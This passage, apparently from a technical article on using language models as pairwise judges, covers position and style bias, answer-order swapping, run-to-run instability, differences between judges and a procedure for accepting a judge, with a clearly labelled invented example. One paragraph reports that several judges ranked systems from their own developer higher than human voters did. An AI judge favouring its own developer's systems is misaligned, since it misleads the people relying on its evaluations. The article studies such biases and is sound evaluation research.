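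| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | MT-Bench: swap | MT-Bench: swap, rubric and reasoning | LLMBar: plain | LLMBar: swap | LLMBar: swap, rubric and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 53.5 |
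| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 81.0 |

On MT-Bench, swapping alone added 0.7 to 4.7 points. Only the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The combined strategy added up to 11.5 points, but reasoning alone added 7 points for Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik did not test the combined prompt in a single order, so it is unclear how much the swap contributed.

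On LLMBar, swapping lowered agreement for every judge, by up to 11 points, and Soumik advises against swapping on such data. Most of this loss comes from the scoring rule. Every LLMBar pair has a correct answer, and a tie counts as wrong. When a judge's verdicts in the two orders contradict each other, a single call is right half the time on average, while swapping always produces a tie. The expected loss is half the share of contradictory pairs, so GPT-4o's loss of 11 points corresponds to contradictions on about 22% of pairs. If ties counted as half right, the loss would disappear.

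MT-Bench has the opposite problem. People declared ties on 24% of its pairs, but four of the five judges did so on only 3% or 4% with the plain prompt. Swapping raised those judges' tie rates to between 13% and 21%, so some of the gain came from declaring more ties. Neither benchmark shows whether swapping made a judge better at picking the winner.

Soumik also measured position bias and found at most 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means always choosing the first slot. This was an easy test, because both slots contained the same text and the judge could call a tie. On real MT-Bench answers, showing GPT-4o each pair in both orders raised its ties from 14 to 83, so its verdicts depended heavily on the order.

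Style bias was much larger. The judges compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings and bullet points, and saw each pair in both orders. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose was 0.10 for GPT-4o, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, and between 0.68 and 0.76 for the other three. Two people who read 30 of these pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough because one reader was Soumik and the two readers agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

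Swapping the order of the answers changed the style bias by at most 0.06. If a new system uses more markdown than its rival, a judge with this bias will favour it about as reliably when it sees both orders as when it sees only one.

### Do near-ties matter?

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker argue that flip rates are a poor guide to how well a judge ranks. Flips occur mostly on near-ties, where a wrong verdict does little harm to a ranking.

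Under the Bradley–Terry model, a wrong verdict matters more when the two texts are further apart in quality. If they differ by Δ in log-odds, reversing the verdict changes the log-likelihood by exactly Δ. A reversal therefore changes it 30 times as much when Δ is 3, where the better text wins 95% of the time, as when Δ is 0.1, where it wins 52.5% of the time. Random flips on near-ties also tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Errors on pairs far apart in quality more often come from the judge applying the wrong criteria, which pushes the same text up or down every time.

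Brocai and Becker checked the argument in a simulation. All the simulated judges agreed with the human verdict on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. Judges that made more errors on distant pairs produced clearly worse rankings.

They then had six real judges rank 200 school texts and 200 student essays, which gave 12 rankings to compare with human ratings. Ranking accuracy correlated with consistency at 0.56 on all pairs, 0.25 on the closest pairs and 0.90 on the most distant pairs. Only the last correlation was statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B gave inconsistent verdicts on 78% of the school-text pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 22%, yet their rankings matched the teachers' almost equally well (0.68 and 0.69).

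This evidence is limited because the 12 rankings come from only six judges and the study focused on small models. More importantly, the judges saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts amounted to ties, so any preference for one position had already cancelled out. The results support tolerating contradictions after correcting for order, but they don't show that judging each pair in only one order is enough.

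The main objection is that near-ties decide close contests. Brocai and Becker accept this for leaderboards of similar systems. Suppose one system's answers are better than another's by 0.1 in log-odds on every question, and the judge adds 0.2 to the log-odds of the answer shown first. If the weaker system's answer is always shown first, that system wins 52.5% of the time.

In best-of-N selection, the objection is weaker than it sounds, because choosing the worse of two almost equal answers does the user little harm. The main danger is that the judge treats two answers as close when they aren't. Norman and colleagues found a median flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench but 17% on JudgeBench, where exactly one answer in every pair is correct. So in maths and coding, a judge can contradict itself even when one answer is right and the other is wrong.

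The pairs that matter therefore depend on what the judge is used for. Consistency on distant pairs is the better test for a judge that ranks systems of very different quality. A judge that compares two versions of a product has to be reliable on near-ties.

### Rerunning the judge in a fixed order

A judge's results can change between runs even when the order of the answers doesn't. *Pinned and Still Unstable* used four judges to compare answers from ten models with older GPT-4 answers, which always came first. Each judge ran ten times with the same model version and a temperature of zero.

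Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different verdicts in two runs on 4.9% of comparisons from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. All ten runs agreed on 87.5% of comparisons, and on the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The changes averaged out in the ranking, and the top one, three and five models were the same in every run.

This was not true of every judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three models changed in more than half of the comparisons between two runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever changed a verdict, but its top five still changed in at least 36% of these comparisons, because the fifth and sixth models were nearly tied.

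The number of questions was a bigger limitation than the judge's randomness. On Arena-Hard, six or seven of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were too close to separate statistically. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from having only 500 prompts and would remain even with a perfectly repeatable judge. When results are close, extra questions therefore usually help more than extra runs.

Repeatable verdicts can also be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small local judges whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

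### Changing the judge

Switching to another judge can change a ranking more than rerunning the same judge. Yagubyan found that a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time and with another judge 76% of the time. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on the order of about 8 of 45 model pairs on Arena-Hard. The study also tested 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs, but only 8 held for every judge in every run. About 13% of the Arena-Hard answers were cut off at a length limit, which may have added to the disagreement.

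*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compares judges' rankings with human votes. Han and Kim registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results. Five judges compared 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems in Chatbot Arena. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties. The last column shows the Kendall correlation between each judge's ranking and the human one.

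| Judge | Same result in both orders | Same result in three runs | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 86.8% | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 84.5% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 100% | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 94.2% | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 80.7% | 0.17 |

Han and Kim predicted a median correlation above 0.8, but it was 0.67. The judge that was most consistent across orders did not produce the best ranking. The least consistent judge, GPT-6 Luna, produced the worst ranking, though it ran with its reasoning switched off.

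Five judges are too few to establish how consistency and ranking accuracy are related. With nine systems, the difference between 0.89 and 0.67 comes from the order of 4 of the 36 pairs. The human reference is also a single vote per pair, and it measures what users liked, which may not be what was correct. The researchers left out one planned judge after seeing some of the results, citing logistical reasons.

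The result for Haiku 4.5 also differs from that in *BayesJudge*, where order determined most of its verdicts. Here it was consistent on 83% of pairs, judging different material and writing a short justification before each verdict.

Some of the judges' disagreement with voters was systematic. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated systems from their own developer higher than the voters did. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while the Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 judges ranked it fourth.

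Collecting more verdicts doesn't make up for an unsuitable judge. For 22 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear gap in the human votes, Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts to identify the winner reliably. GPT-6 Luna failed to do so for 16 of the pairs, even with 100 verdicts.

A second judge helps only partly. Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite each made one mistake, and it was the same one, so comparing them would not have revealed it. Requiring either of them to agree with Luna gave a conclusion for only 8 of 23 pairs of systems, and 7 of those conclusions were correct. Han and Kim suggest using a small set of human labels to find out which judge suits the task.

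### An acceptance procedure

The following steps test whether a corrected judge is good enough for a particular use.

1. **Collect human labels.** Draw about 400 pairs from real use, each from a different question, with a known share of near-ties. At least two people should label each pair without seeing the judge's verdict. Their agreement with each other shows how reliable the labels are, and it varies widely between tasks. Nine raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.967, far better than the two people who judged research ideas.
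2. **Set the limits.** Before looking at any results, decide on the largest acceptable excess flip rate, loss of accuracy and cost.
3. **Compare accuracy before and after the correction.** Use the same pairs, count ties as half right, and report near-ties separately. Turning contradictions into ties can't change the accuracy averaged over both orders, but averaging probabilities, changing the prompt or replacing the judge can. If a fifth of the verdicts flip, 400 pairs are enough to detect a gain of about 3 points from averaging.
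4. **Measure the excess flip rate with its interval.** Do this for the original judge and for the complete corrected procedure, swapping the answers before they enter it. Two-order judging should then have an excess near zero, and a larger value points to a software error.
5. **Compare the final rankings.** Compute the ranking with and without the correction, then repeat the evaluation with a second judge from another developer. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends at least five runs. If the systems format their answers differently, also run a version with the formatting removed.
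6. **Calculate the cost per decision.** Include the second order, repeated calls and failed replies. List the human labels separately, because they are a one-off cost.
7. **Retest after every change.** A new model version, a new prompt or a new kind of answer requires a new audit. The human labels remain usable as long as the questions and answers are still typical.

A published evaluation should include:

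- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, including the reasoning level
- the source of the pairs and the share of near-ties
- the rules for ties, contradictory verdicts and failed replies
- the counts of each combination of verdicts over the two orders
- the agreement among the human labellers, and the judge's accuracy before and after the correction
- the excess flip rate with its interval
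- the ranking from every run and every judge
- the cost per decision
- the raw verdicts, if privacy allows

### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A company wants to know whether the new version of its support assistant is better than the current one. Its judge is a small open model that returns probabilities, and the judge has always seen the current version's answer first.

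Two people label 400 pairs, and a third person decides the 120 on which they disagree. Half of the pairs are near-ties, as in real use. The company sets three limits: the whole interval for the excess flip rate must be below 5 points, accuracy may fall by no more than 2 points, and 1,000 decisions may cost at most $1.

Swapping the answers changes 76 of the 400 verdicts, and repeating the prompt changes 20. Of the 76 flips, 61 favour the first slot. The original judge therefore fails, and the company tries averaging its probabilities over both orders.

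| Check | One call | Both orders, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 200 clear pairs | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| Accuracy on 200 near-ties | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Excess flip rate (95% interval) | 14 points (10 to 18) | 0 points (−2 to 2) |
| New version's wins on 2,000 other questions (95% interval) | 47% (45 to 49) | 53% (51 to 55) |
| Cost per 1,000 decisions | $0.20 | $0.40 |

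The accuracy in the first column is the average over both orders. The interval for the 2-point gain runs from −0.1 to 4.1, so the company can rule out a serious loss but can't claim an improvement. The effect on the comparison is much larger. With the new version always in the second slot, the old setup would have led the company to reject it, and the result would have looked statistically significant.

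The new version wins in four further runs, with a second judge and after the company removes all formatting. The company accepts the corrected judge for comparing versions but doesn't use it to reward single answers in training, because three in eight of its verdicts on near-ties are wrong.

At $1 each, the 920 human labels cost $920, while the 2,000 decisions cost $0.80. When the company switches to another model at a similar price, it can reuse the labels and repeat the audit for less than a dollar.
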